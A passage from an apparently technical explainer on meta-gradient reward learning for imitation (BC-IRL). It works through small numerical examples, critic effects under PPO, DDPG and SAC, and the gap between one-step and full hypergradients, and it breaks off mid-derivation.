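A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update in one state changes the output in others. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) derives the inner product for a network with several layers. Each layer contributes the similarity of its inputs in the two cases, multiplied by the similarity of the gradients backpropagated to it. This product is large and positive when the layer's inputs are similar and both cases need the same correction to its output.

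Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, study the same kind of inner product for networks that estimate action values. They arrange the inner products in a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, with a row and a column for each state-action pair. The off-diagonal entries determine how an update at one pair affects the estimates at others. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such a kernel to express the policy-gradient update of a neural policy. Two states are "similar" here if an update at one changes the output at the other, whether or not their current outputs are alike, as *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains for value functions.

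So an exploratory action trains the reward only to the extent that the policy network's response there changes together with its response near the recorded targets. A reach towards a target 40 centimetres away trains the reward well if the two responses change together, and contributes little if they don't. The quality of the learned reward in new places therefore depends on both the reward network and the policy network trained with it.

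The connection can also be misleading. Suppose a thin wall separates two points a few centimetres apart. The expert's demonstrations cover the near side, where the way round the wall is to the left, but on the far side it is to the right. A smooth policy network gives nearly the same response at both points, so reinforcing a leftward move on the far side also makes the expert's leftward move more likely on the near side. The bracket is therefore positive, and the reward changes to favour the leftward move on the far side, where it is wrong. Achiam and colleagues list this kind of over-generalisation among the causes of instability in value learning. In BC-IRL, more demonstrations on the far side would help, because their brackets would be negative.

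### An example with two actions

The calculation is short with one state, one time step and two actions. The policy chooses action 1 with probability $p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The reward parameters are the rewards of the two actions, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Initially, $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$, and both rewards are 0. Both step sizes, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are 1. The expert picks action 1 80% of the time. Every gradient below is an exact average over the possible actions, so there is no sampling noise.

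**The policy update.** The average reward is $p r_1 + (1-p) r_2$, so the advantages are $A_1 = (1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$ and $A_2 = -p(r_1 - r_2)$. The gradients of the log-probabilities are $1-p$ for action 1 and $-p$ for action 2. Weighting each action by how often the policy takes it gives

$$g = p(1-p)(1-p)(r_1-r_2) + (1-p)(-p)(-p)(r_1-r_2) = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2).$$

Both rewards are 0, so $g = 0$ and $\theta' = 0$.

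**The outer loss.** With $p' = \text{sigmoid}(\theta')$, the loss is $L = -0.8 \log p' - 0.2 \log(1-p')$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta'} = -0.8(1-p') + 0.2\,p' = p' - 0.8 = -0.3,$$

so a higher $\theta'$ would lower the loss.

**The effect of the rewards on the update.** Differentiating $\theta' = \theta + p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$ with $\theta$ held fixed gives $\partial\theta'/\partial r_1 = p(1-p) = 0.25$ and $\partial\theta'/\partial r_2 = -0.25$.

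The chain rule gives $dL/dr_1 = -0.3 \times 0.25 = -0.075$ and $dL/dr_2 = +0.075$. Stepping against these gradients updates the rewards to $r_1 = +0.075$ and $r_2 = -0.075$.

The gap between the rewards is now 0.15, so the next policy update moves $\theta$ to $0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$ and raises the probability of action 1 from 0.5 to about 0.509.

The bracket formula gives the same result. The expert's average gradient is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Trying action 1 moves the policy in the direction $+0.5$, so its bracket is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. The bracket for action 2 is $-0.15$. Raising $r_1$ by one unit raises $A_1$ by 0.5 and lowers $A_2$ by 0.5. The policy tries each action half the time, so the average is $0.5(0.15 \times 0.5) + 0.5(-0.15 \times -0.5) = 0.075$, and the minus sign in front of the formula makes it $-0.075$.

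In the first round the policy didn't change, but the reward did. The derivative measures how a slightly different reward would have changed the update, so it can be nonzero even when the actual update is zero. The table continues for two more rounds, and $r_2 = -r_1$ throughout.

| Round | $r_1$ before | $\theta$ after policy update | Probability of action 1 | $dL/d\theta'$ | $r_1$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
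| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.300 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | 0.509 | −0.291 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.528 | −0.272 | 0.216 |

The policy's steps grow from 0 to 0.0375 to about 0.074, even though the loss gradient is shrinking, because each round adds to the rewards left by the previous one.

The order of the steps also matters. Wang and colleagues discard the trial update, then update the student from its original parameters with the corrected weights. On that schedule, the policy in the example would reach 0.0375 in the first round. BC-IRL keeps the policy update that exposes a fault in the reward, and the correction takes effect one round later.

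The size of the reward also depends on how the policy is parameterized. Suppose the policy in the example has one parameter per action, as in a lookup table, and $\theta$ is the difference between the two. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the exact gradient for such a policy, which with one state and one step is each action's probability times its advantage. The two parameters now move by $0.25(r_1-r_2)$ in opposite directions, so every reward has twice the effect on the log-odds. The first reward update gives rewards of $\pm 0.15$ instead of $\pm 0.075$, and the next policy update moves the log-odds by 0.15, four times as far as before. Both versions can represent the same policies and have the same expert.

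### When the gradients come from samples

A real program has to estimate the policy gradient from a batch of experience. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) show in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that this biases the meta-gradient even if the estimate is right on average, because the outer loss gradient is a nonlinear function of $\theta'$, and the average of a nonlinear function generally differs from its value at the average.

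An extreme case of the two-action example shows how bad this can get. We keep $\theta = 0$ but set $r_1 = 4$ and $r_2 = 0$, and we estimate the policy gradient from a single action, using the raw reward in place of the advantage. If the policy samples action 1, the update is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. If it samples action 2, the update is 0. The average update is 1, which is correct.

With the exact update, $\theta' = 1$ and $p' = 0.731$. This is below 0.8, so the meta-gradient for $r_1$ is $0.25 \times (0.731 - 0.8) = -0.017$, and the reward for action 1 should go up. With the sampled update, $r_1$ affects $\theta'$ only when the policy tries action 1. Then $\theta' = 2$, $p' = 0.881$ and the meta-gradient is $0.5 \times (0.881 - 0.8) = 0.040$. Otherwise the meta-gradient is zero. The average is $+0.020$, so the expected change lowers the reward for action 1, which is the wrong direction.

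Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on this bias that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and, for a single update, is proportional to the policy step size. A batch of 4,096 time steps and small policy steps should keep the bias far smaller than in this example. Averaging more reward updates would not remove the bias if each came from a small batch.

### What the computer has to differentiate

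Let $J(\theta,\psi)$ be the expected return under the learned reward, so that the policy gradient is $g = \nabla_\theta J$. The derivative of a single update with respect to the reward is

$$\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\psi} = \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi}.$$

This is a mixed second derivative, taken once in the policy parameters and once in the reward parameters. The policy Hessian, $H = \nabla_\theta^2 J$, appears only with two or more updates, because the second update starts from a point that already depends on $\psi$. If $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the mixed derivatives at the first and second updates, and $H_1$ is the Hessian at the second, then the derivative of the twice-updated policy parameters with respect to $\psi$ is $\alpha(I + \alpha H_1)M_0 + \alpha M_1$. Liu and colleagues give the general formula, in which each further update adds another factor containing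 a Hessian.

The program never has to build the mixed-derivative matrix. Szot and colleagues use networks with one hidden layer of 128 units. With ten inputs (seven joint positions and three target coordinates) and seven outputs, such a policy has about 2,300 parameters and the reward network about 1,500, so the matrix would have some 3.6 million entries. Instead, the program can compute the vector $v = \nabla_{\theta'}L$, treat it as a constant, and differentiate the single number $\alpha\, v \cdot g(\theta,\psi)$ with respect to $\psi$. Automatic differentiation does the equivalent of this by recording each operation in a graph and working backwards through it:

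```
repeat:
    states, actions = run(policy θ)             # stored as plain data
    adv   = advantages(r_ψ(states), V_φ(states))  # still linked to ψ
    J     = mean(adv * log π_θ(actions | states))
    g     = gradient(J, θ, keep_graph=True)     # g is a function of ψ
    θ_new = θ + α * g
    L     = -mean(log π_θ_new(a_E | s_E))       # recorded pairs
    ψ     = ψ - β * gradient(L, ψ)              # back through θ_new
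    φ     = φ - η * gradient(critic_loss, φ)
    θ     = values(θ_new)                       # keep policy, drop graph
```

The implementation is more complicated because it updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move on one batch. For the arm, it makes four passes over each batch, split into four parts, for a total of 16 gradient steps, which Szot and colleagues count as one policy update. If the derivative runs through all 16 steps, it includes Hessians, and the one-step formula describes only the first step. PPO also stops reinforcing an action once its probability has changed by more than a set margin in the favoured direction. That experience then contributes nothing to the gradient step, and so nothing to the reward's gradient through that step.

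The optimiser also changes the formula. Szot and colleagues use Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Wang and colleagues derive the result for a variant of Adam with a cap on the overall size of the gradient. The credit for an experience is still an inner product, but the outer gradient first passes through the derivatives of the cap and the optimiser. This gives some parameters more weight than others and can reverse the sign of a particular experience's credit. In an extreme case, Adam's first step moves every parameter by about $\alpha$ whatever the size of its gradient, so a small change in the reward barely changes the update, and the reward function receives almost no gradient from it.

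Ordinary actor-critic code treats the advantages as constants when it updates the policy, because the update doesn't require a derivative with respect to the reward. Reusing that code unchanged here removes the only gradient path from $L$ to $\psi$, so the reward function isn't trained.

The other is the last line, which keeps the policy but discards the record of how earlier rewards shaped it. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) apply the same chain rule to settings such as the discount factor, and keep a running estimate of these older effects that fades at an adjustable rate. When the rate is set so that only the latest update counts, they call the result a greedy meta-gradient and say it "may often be sufficient". *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) also drops the older effects and acknowledges that this biases the gradient.

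## What the critic passes on and what it blocks

The one-step meta-gradient multiplies each bracket by $\partial A_t/\partial\psi$, the change in an action's advantage when the reward parameters change. This derivative was simple in the two-action example because the episode ended after one step, so there were no future rewards to estimate. For an arm that moves for 20 steps, the algorithm uses a critic to estimate them, and $\partial A_t/\partial\psi$ depends on how the algorithm combines the critic with the reward.

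PPO puts the learned reward directly into the advantage, and so does A2C (advantage actor-critic), which Zheng and colleagues used for their Atari agents. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic), the policy update contains only the critic, so the reward affects the policy only by training the critic.

### When the reward enters the advantage

Written out in full, the generalised advantage estimate of Schulman and colleagues is

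$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \left[ r_{t+l} + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+l+1}) - V_\phi(s_{t+l}) \right].$$

The reward from $k$ steps later appears once, in the term with $l=k$. If the critic stays fixed, the derivatives are therefore

$$\frac{\partial A_t}{\partial r_{t+k}} = (\gamma\lambda)^k, \qquad \frac{\partial A_t}{\partial \psi} = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \nabla_\psi r_\psi(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}).$$

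Zheng and colleagues derived LIRPG for a learner without a critic, where the weight is $\gamma^k$. But their MuJoCo agents used a critic, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The table compares the two weights at these settings.

| Steps until the reward | Weight with a fixed critic, $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ | Weight from discounting alone, $\gamma^k$ | Share that the fixed critic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
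| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 19 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 62% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 92% |

The last column is $1-\lambda^k$. If a change in the reward lasts, the critic eventually learns new forecasts, and the reward then has its full effect on the policy. The derivative omits the part of this effect that comes through the new forecasts. In the arm's 20-step reaches, the last reward comes 19 steps after the first action, so at these settings the derivative would omit more than half of that reward's effect.

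A2C can have a sharper cutoff. The Atari agents in Zheng et al. act for five steps between updates and use the critic's value estimate in place of all later rewards. If the critic is held fixed, the advantage estimate for the first action depends on all five rewards, the estimate for the last action depends only on the fifth, and later rewards have zero weight.

Another way to see the loss is through what Schulman and colleagues call the response function,

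$$\chi(k; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+k} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+k} \mid s_t],$$

which is how much an action changes the expected reward $k$ steps later. The exact advantage is $\sum_k \gamma^k \chi(k)$. Averaged over experience, the derivative with a fixed critic is the derivative of $\sum_k (\gamma\lambda)^k \chi(k)$, as if the agent had a discount factor of 0.94 instead of 0.99. Rewards matter over a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps for the policy but only about 17 for the gradient that trains the reward.

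Holding the critic fixed gives more weight to rewards that come soon after an action. Suppose a robot's first move determines which of two rooms it will be in 50 steps later, and the expert always ends up in the same room. The outer loop could correct the policy by raising the reward in that room or in the first state on the way there. With a fixed critic, the gradient for the early state is about 21 times as large as for the room, compared with 1.7 times with discounting alone. The learned reward will therefore tend to be higher for early signs of the expert's behaviour than for its outcome.

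Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes this bias, because every reward then enters the advantage directly, but it makes both the policy update and the meta-gradient noisier. Subtracting $V_\phi(s_t)$ from the return reduces the noise in the advantage but not in its derivative with respect to the reward parameters, because the critic is held fixed and its derivative is zero.

At the other extreme, $\lambda = 0$, the derivative contains only the immediate reward. If that reward depends only on the state in which the arm acts, it is the same whatever the arm does, so its effect on the policy update averages to zero. Szot and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by crediting each action with rewards from the next state onwards.

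### Forecasts of an old reward

A fixed critic is also out of date, because it learned its forecasts from earlier versions of the reward and BC-IRL changes the reward after every policy update. Small changes in the reward can add up over many steps. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) uses the bound that if two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ in any situation, their optimal values differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The same bound holds for the value of a fixed policy, and over 20 steps it falls to about $18\epsilon$.

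Xu and colleagues noticed the same danger when they adapted the discount factor during training. A critic trained to predict short-term returns could suddenly become inaccurate when the discount factor rose. They gave the current settings to the critic and the policy as extra inputs, so both could adjust without relearning. This is practical for one or two numbers, but the arm's reward network has about 1,500 parameters.

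An alternative is to estimate the missing derivative directly. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) defines a second value function, $U(s)$, as the discounted sum of future reward gradients $\nabla_\psi r_\psi$ starting from state $s$. It satisfies a recursion like the one for ordinary values, so an algorithm similar to Q-learning can estimate it by treating the gradient as the reward. In an actor-critic update, the derivative of $\delta_t$ would then be

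$$\nabla_\psi r_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t),$$

which restores the weight $\gamma^k$ on later rewards if $U$ is accurate. The drawback is that $U$ has one component for every reward parameter. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) also derives the derivative of the action value with respect to the outer parameters, and proves that unbiased estimates of the corresponding derivative of the advantage are possible.

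### When only the critic sees the reward

DDPG trains a critic $Q_\phi(s,a)$ that estimates the value of each action, and changes the policy in the direction that raises this estimate:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_\theta Q_\phi(s, \pi_\theta(s))\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the action that the policy outputs. SAC uses a stochastic policy and adds an entropy bonus, but it also updates the policy through the gradient of $Q_\phi$. Neither formula contains $\psi$. If the program differentiates only this step, $\partial\theta'/\partial\psi$ is zero and the reward receives no training signal.

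Szot and colleagues exclude DDPG and SAC from BC-IRL for this reason, although they list SAC as future work. Both algorithms are attractive because they can reuse old experience many times, whereas PPO needs a fresh batch for each update.

The reward does affect the critic, which learns by moving $Q_\phi(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r_\psi(s,a) + \gamma Q_{\bar\phi}(s', \pi_\theta(s')),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic's parameters. The solution is to include this step in the differentiation, which is called *unrolling* it. For one stored action, a gradient step on half the squared error gives

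$$\phi' = \phi + \eta\,\big(y - Q_\phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi Q_\phi(s,a), \qquad \frac{\partial\phi'}{\partial\psi} = \eta\, \nabla_\phi Q_\phi(s,a)\, \nabla_\psi r_\psi(s,a)^{\top}.$$

The policy then takes a step using the updated critic in some state $\tilde s$. Applying the chain rule from $\psi$ to $\phi'$ to $\theta'$ to the imitation loss gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\psi} = \alpha\eta \left[ \nabla_{\theta'}L^{\top}\, \frac{\partial^2 Q_{\phi'}(\tilde s, \pi_\theta(\tilde s))}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi'}\, \nabla_\phi Q_\phi(s,a) \right] \nabla_\psi r_\psi(s,a).$$

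The bracket is again a single number, which measures whether raising the critic's estimate for the stored action would change the slope at $\tilde s$ so that the policy moves closer to the expert. The gradient now depends on how both networks generalise between states.

A small example shows the effect of the factor $\alpha\eta$. There is one state, the policy outputs the number $\theta = 0$, and the expert's action is 1. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta'-1)^2$, the reward is $r_\psi(a) = \psi a$, and the critic is $Q_\phi(a) = \phi a$, with $\psi$ and $\phi$ both starting at 0. The episode ends after one action, and both step sizes are 0.1. The agent tries the action 0.5.

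1. The critic step gives $\phi' = 0.1 \times 0.5\psi \times 0.5 = 0.025\psi$.
2. The slope of the critic is $\phi'$, so the policy step gives $\theta' = 0.1 \times 0.025\psi = 0.0025\psi$.
3. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta'$ is $-1$, so $dL/d\psi = -0.0025$.

If the critic had fully learned the reward, $\phi'$ would equal $\psi$ and the gradient would be $-0.1$, which is 40 times as large. Unrolling 40 critic steps on the same experience would recover about 64% of that gradient, but would require keeping all 40 steps in memory.

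A larger $\beta$ easily fixes a gradient that is uniformly too small, but missing later rewards are harder to fix. One critic step transmits only immediate rewards, because later rewards enter the target only through $Q_{\bar\phi}$, which comes from earlier training. With a lookup-table critic, each further update carries a reward back by one time step, so a reward 19 steps after the first action needs at least 19 more updates to affect that action's value. Unrolling fewer updates misses this effect, similar to PPO at $\lambda = 0$.

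A program that uses PPO can also unroll the critic's update. In BC-IRL, this update normally affects the advantages only in the next round. If the program instead updated the critic before computing the advantages, the gradient would have a term proportional to $\alpha\eta$ in addition to the direct term, which is proportional to $\alpha$.

### Separating the immediate reward

There is another way to give the reward a direct path to a DDPG or SAC policy. Deka, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *ARC*, split the action value into

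$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + C(s,a),$$

where $C$, the *residual critic*, estimates only the rewards after the present one. The policy then follows the slope of $r$, which the program can compute exactly, plus the slope of the learned $C$.

The split arises because training fits a critic's values, while DDPG and SAC use its slope, and a critic with accurate values can still have the wrong slope. Deka and colleagues prove this by adding a small, fast ripple to a function. A ripple of height 0.01 changes the value by at most 0.01, but if it is narrow enough, it can change the slope by 10 or any other amount.

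They tested the idea in adversarial imitation learning, where the classifier supplies the reward. On four simulated bodies, with ten runs for each method, the residual critic improved the average return of both imitation algorithms they tried. The return of one of them, f-MAX-RKL, rose from 4,069 to 4,754 on Walker2d, but only from 3,417 to 3,433 on Hopper, which is within the spread between runs. On a real robot arm pushing a block to a target, the same algorithm's return improved from −2.03 to −1.25, where zero is perfect.

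Deka and colleagues also tried leaving out $C$ and following only the slope of the immediate reward, so the learner's gradient ignored later rewards. On Ant, the return fell from about 5,950 to 998.

ARC uses the reward's slope to train the policy and trains the classifier separately. Its split between the immediate reward and $C$ would also help a method that learns the reward through the policy, because $\psi$ would then appear in the policy step. In the one-state example, the gradient would be $-0.1$ without unrolling the critic. Later rewards would still be missing from the gradient, since they are inside $C$.

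However, the split would not help the arm as Szot and colleagues set it up. Their reward takes only the state as input, so the gradient of the immediate reward with respect to the action is zero. Deka and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs rewards that depend on both states and actions. Using this direct path would therefore require giving up state-only rewards, which Szot and colleagues chose because earlier work found that they generalise better.

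### Judging the critic, or training a loss

The outer loss does not have to measure the policy. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, use it to measure the critic, so the chain is shorter and the gradient scales with $\eta$ instead of $\alpha\eta$. Their data are preferences between pairs of short behaviour clips. The usual way to learn a reward from such data is to assume that the first clip wins with probability

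$$\frac{\exp R_1}{\exp R_1 + \exp R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total learned rewards of the two clips, and to fit the reward to the recorded choices.

Meta-Reward-Net also tests the reward through the critic. It updates a copy of the critic once on the current reward, then predicts each preference from the copy's values for the first state and action of the two clips. The error in these predictions is the outer loss. The method differentiates this loss back through the critic update and changes the reward so that a critic updated on it will predict the preferences better. It then discards the copy and updates the real critic on the improved reward.

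Liu, Bai and colleagues tested this on nine simulated robot tasks, running each method ten times. A script with access to the true returns made the choices. With few comparisons, their method did better than PEBBLE, which is the same SAC-based learner without the extra test. On two of the tasks, they varied the number of comparisons from 100 to 2,000, and the advantage shrank as the number rose. This suggests that the critic's performance contains useful information when preferences are scarce.

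The evidence that the critic itself became more accurate is weaker. Its mean squared error was 0.10 on the Walker task, compared with 0.12 for PEBBLE, and 0.48 on a door-opening task, compared with 0.52. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The experiments also can't show whether the critic's test could train a reward on its own, because the method keeps the usual preference loss. Liu, Bai and colleagues consider both necessary.

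The test cannot account for what happened later in a clip. The clip's first state and action contain no information about it, and the critic's value for them predicts what the current policy would do next. Liu, Bai and colleagues list the inability to tell good actions from bad ones within a trajectory as a limitation.

A method can also avoid the problem by learning a loss for the policy instead of a reward. *Online Meta-Critic Learning for Off-Policy Actor-Critic Methods* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains an extra policy loss, called a meta-critic. Each round compares two trial policies, one updated with the ordinary critic alone and the other with the extra loss as well. The method then adjusts the meta-critic in the direction that would improve the second policy's score, which the ordinary critic computes on a separate batch of experience. Because the extra loss appears directly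 in the policy update, its gradient doesn't have to pass through the ordinary critic's training.

Zhou and colleagues report that adding a meta-critic raised the best returns of DDPG, TD3 (a variant of DDPG) and SAC on most of ten tasks. Some of the gain may come from extra computation. On HalfCheetah, the meta-critic raised DDPG's best return from 8,440 to 15,809, but giving DDPG more updates without the meta-critic raised it to 15,005. On the other tasks, extra updates helped DDPG less or made it worse.

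They also tested LIRPG, the learned bonus of Zheng and colleagues, with PPO on seven standard tasks, and it made PPO worse on all seven. They attribute this to the bonus affecting the policy in a noisy, indirect way. But these tasks already gave a reward at every step, so a bonus had less to add than in the delayed-reward tasks where LIRPG had helped.

A learned loss has two disadvantages for a designer who has 100 recordings and no reward. The meta-critic needs an ordinary critic to evaluate the policy, and that critic learns from a reward, which the designer doesn't have. The default meta-critic also takes its input from the last hidden layer of the current policy network, so it reveals little about the task and can't readily be used with a new network.

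The second disadvantage is avoidable. In *Model Based Meta Learning of Critics for Policy Gradients*, Bechtle, Righetti and Meier (2022) learn a critic that takes the state, action and goal as input and can train new policies for new goals. They train the critic by differentiating a known task cost through the policy update and a model of the robot. Because training requires that cost, their method also solves a different problem from the arm's.

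### How a reward can cancel the critic's errors

Methods that do learn a reward have a further problem when the critic is wrong. The outer loss measures only the updated policy's behaviour. If the critic's errors move the policy away from the expert, and the program can change only the reward, the gradient changes the reward to compensate for those errors.

To see how, write the critic as $V_\phi = V^\pi + e$, where $V^\pi$ is the correct value and $e(s)$ is the error in each state. The one-step advantage estimate becomes

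$$\delta_t = \left[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\right] + \left[\gamma e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)\right].$$

The second bracket has the form of potential-based shaping, with the critic's error as the potential. Schulman and colleagues show that their advantage estimate is a sum of shaped rewards with the critic as the potential, but with the steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$. Because of that discount, the errors don't fully cancel over a trajectory. The total error in $A_t$ is

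$$-e(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 1} (\gamma\lambda)^{l-1}\, e(s_{t+l}).$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't change the policy gradient on average. The sum pushes the policy towards states that the critic overrates, except at $\lambda = 1$, where the sum is zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's error in the next state has a weight of only 0.05, but if the critic overrates a whole region by the same amount, the weights over a long stay there add up to about 0.83.

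For example, suppose an agent can move to state X or state Y, and the expert chooses each half the time. No reward follows either state, so both should have a value of 0, but the critic gives Y a value of 0.3. Let $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. With equal rewards for reaching X and Y, each policy update makes Y more likely. The outer loop then lowers the reward for Y and raises the reward for X. The policy matches the expert and stays there only when the reward for X is 0.3 higher. The imitation loss is then at its minimum, but the learned reward is higher for X even though the expert has no preference.

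If the critic later corrects its forecast for Y, the gap in the reward starts to push the policy towards X, and the outer loop has to remove that gap. During joint training the reward can keep following the critic, but freezing the reward also freezes whatever correction it contains. If the critic's error is permanent, for instance because its network is too small to tell two states apart, the correction can be permanent too.

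A reward that depends on both the old and the new state can safely correct for the critic's error by subtracting the whole error term, $\gamma e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$. This is potential-based shaping with potential $-e$, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, and $V^\pi + e$ is the correct critic for the new reward. In the example, the agent would lose 0.3 on entering Y and get it back on leaving. A reward that depends only on the state generally can't do this, because it would have to add the 0.3 back in the states that follow Y, which the agent may also reach without passing through Y.

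A correction to the reward that offsets a bad critic is useful if the reward is only a tool for training this particular learner, but it is an error if a designer wants to know what the expert was trying to do.

A designer can test whether the reward is compensating for the critic's errors by freezing the policy and the reward, training a new critic on that reward until its forecasts stop improving, and then repeating the last policy update with the new critic. If the imitation loss is clearly higher than with the old critic, the reward probably was compensating for the old critic's errors.

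## What is lost by stopping after one step

Even with a perfect critic, the one-step meta-gradient measures only how the reward affects the next policy update. A designer who plans to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it needs to know how the reward affects the policy at the end of that training. The *full hypergradient*, the derivative through the complete inner training, measures this effect and can point in the opposite direction from the one-step meta-gradient.

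### How the policy responds in the long run

Suppose the policy has reached an optimum $\theta^*(\psi)$, where the expected return $J$ under the learned reward has zero slope. If the reward changes slightly, the optimum moves so that the slope stays at zero. Differentiating the condition $\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*(\psi),\psi) = 0$ with respect to $\psi$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\psi} + M = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\psi} = -H^{-1}M,$$

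where $H$ is the policy Hessian and $M$ is the mixed derivative in policy and reward parameters. A single update gives $\alpha M$ instead.

A series connects the two. Close to the optimum, $H$ and $M$ barely change from one update to the next, and the general formula from Liu and colleagues simplifies, for $K$ updates, to

$$\frac{d\theta_K}{d\psi} = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(I+\alpha H)^k M.$$

This is a geometric series whose first term is the one-step derivative. It converges to $-H^{-1}M$ if the return curves downwards in every direction and no curvature exceeds $2/\alpha$, which is also the condition for the policy updates to converge.

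In a direction with curvature $h$, the full series sums to $1/h$ and its first term is $\alpha$, so one step accounts for a fraction $\alpha h$ of the full response. A policy completes most of its response within a few updates in a steeply curved direction, but may need thousands in a flat one.

If all curvatures were equal, the one-step gradient would be a smaller copy of the full one, and a larger reward step size $\beta$ would make up the difference. The same is true with a single policy parameter, as in the earlier example with two actions. That example has no finite optimum, because raising $\theta$ always increases the expected reward when $r_1 > r_2$. Adding an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$ gives the optimum $\theta^* = (r_1-r_2)/\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, the full gradient for $r_1$ is $-0.3$ and the one-step gradient is $-0.075$, so both raise $r_1$.

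### An example with the wrong sign

With two policy parameters and unequal curvatures, the signs can differ. Let there be one reward parameter, and let the return be

$$J = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.01\,\theta_1^2 + 5\,\theta_2^2\right) + \psi(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

The policy starts at $\theta = (0,0)$, its optimum for $\psi = 0$, with policy step size $\alpha = 0.1$ and $M = (1,1)$. The gradient of the imitation loss is $(-0.1, 1)$, so increasing $\theta_1$ lowers the loss, and increasing $\theta_2$ raises it ten times as fast.

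After one step, each policy parameter has moved by 0.1 per unit of $\psi$, and the gradient for the reward is

$$0.1\times(-0.1 + 1) = +0.09.$$

In the long run, $\theta_1$ moves by $1/0.01 = 100$ per unit of $\psi$ and $\theta_2$ by only $1/5 = 0.2$. The full hypergradient is

$$-0.1\times 100 + 1\times 0.2 = -9.8.$$

The one-step method therefore lowers $\psi$ when it should raise it. The table shows the gradient for other numbers of steps.

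| Inner steps $K$ | Gradient for $\psi$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.09 |
| 5 | +0.14 |
| 16 | +0.04 |
| 21 | −0.01 |
| 100 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | −6.1 |
| No limit | −9.8 |

The estimate is worse after five steps than after one, because by then $\theta_2$ has completed most of its response while $\theta_1$ has barely responded.

Training the reward and policy together does not necessarily correct the mistake. For example, the loss $\frac{1}{2}[(\theta_1-0.1)^2 + (\theta_2+1)^2]$ has the gradient above at the starting point. With a small enough $\beta$, joint training settles at $\psi \approx -0.009$, where the policy is optimal and the one-step gradient is zero. By then, the imitation loss has risen from 0.505 to 0.996. The best reward, at $\psi \approx 0.001$, gives a loss of 0.500.

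The error arises because a single reward parameter has to trade $\theta_1$ off against $\theta_2$, and the one-step gradient wrongly estimates how far each will move. If the reward had a separate parameter for each, the one-step gradient would vanish only where both policy parameters matched the expert's, and the full hypergradient would vanish there too. The one-step gradient is therefore safest when the reward is flexible enough for the policy to match the expert exactly. It is unclear whether this holds for the robot arm. Its reward network has fewer parameters than its policy, so the reward cannot control every policy parameter independently, but matching the expert may not require that.

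### Past rewards, new states and old data

The one-step method also treats the starting policy as a constant, although earlier versions of the reward shaped it. If the reward had been slightly different throughout training, the effect on the policy would have built up according to

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\psi} = (I+\alpha H_t)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\psi} + \alpha M_t.$$

BC-IRL drops the first term on the right. Near an optimum, unrolling this recursion gives the same series as before, so ignoring past updates loses the same information as ignoring future ones. The decaying trace that Xu and colleagues keep would not fix the example, because it replaces the matrix $I+\alpha H_t$ with a single number $\mu$ below 1. This eventually multiplies the one-step gradient by $1/(1-\mu)$ and leaves its sign unchanged.

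A different error concerns which states the arm visits. In a single update from a fixed policy, the batch already exists when the reward changes, and the outer loss uses only the recordings. From the second update on, the reward influences the policy that collects the next batch. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, study the term that accounts for this, which they call the sampling correction. For an imitation loss, the corrected gradient is

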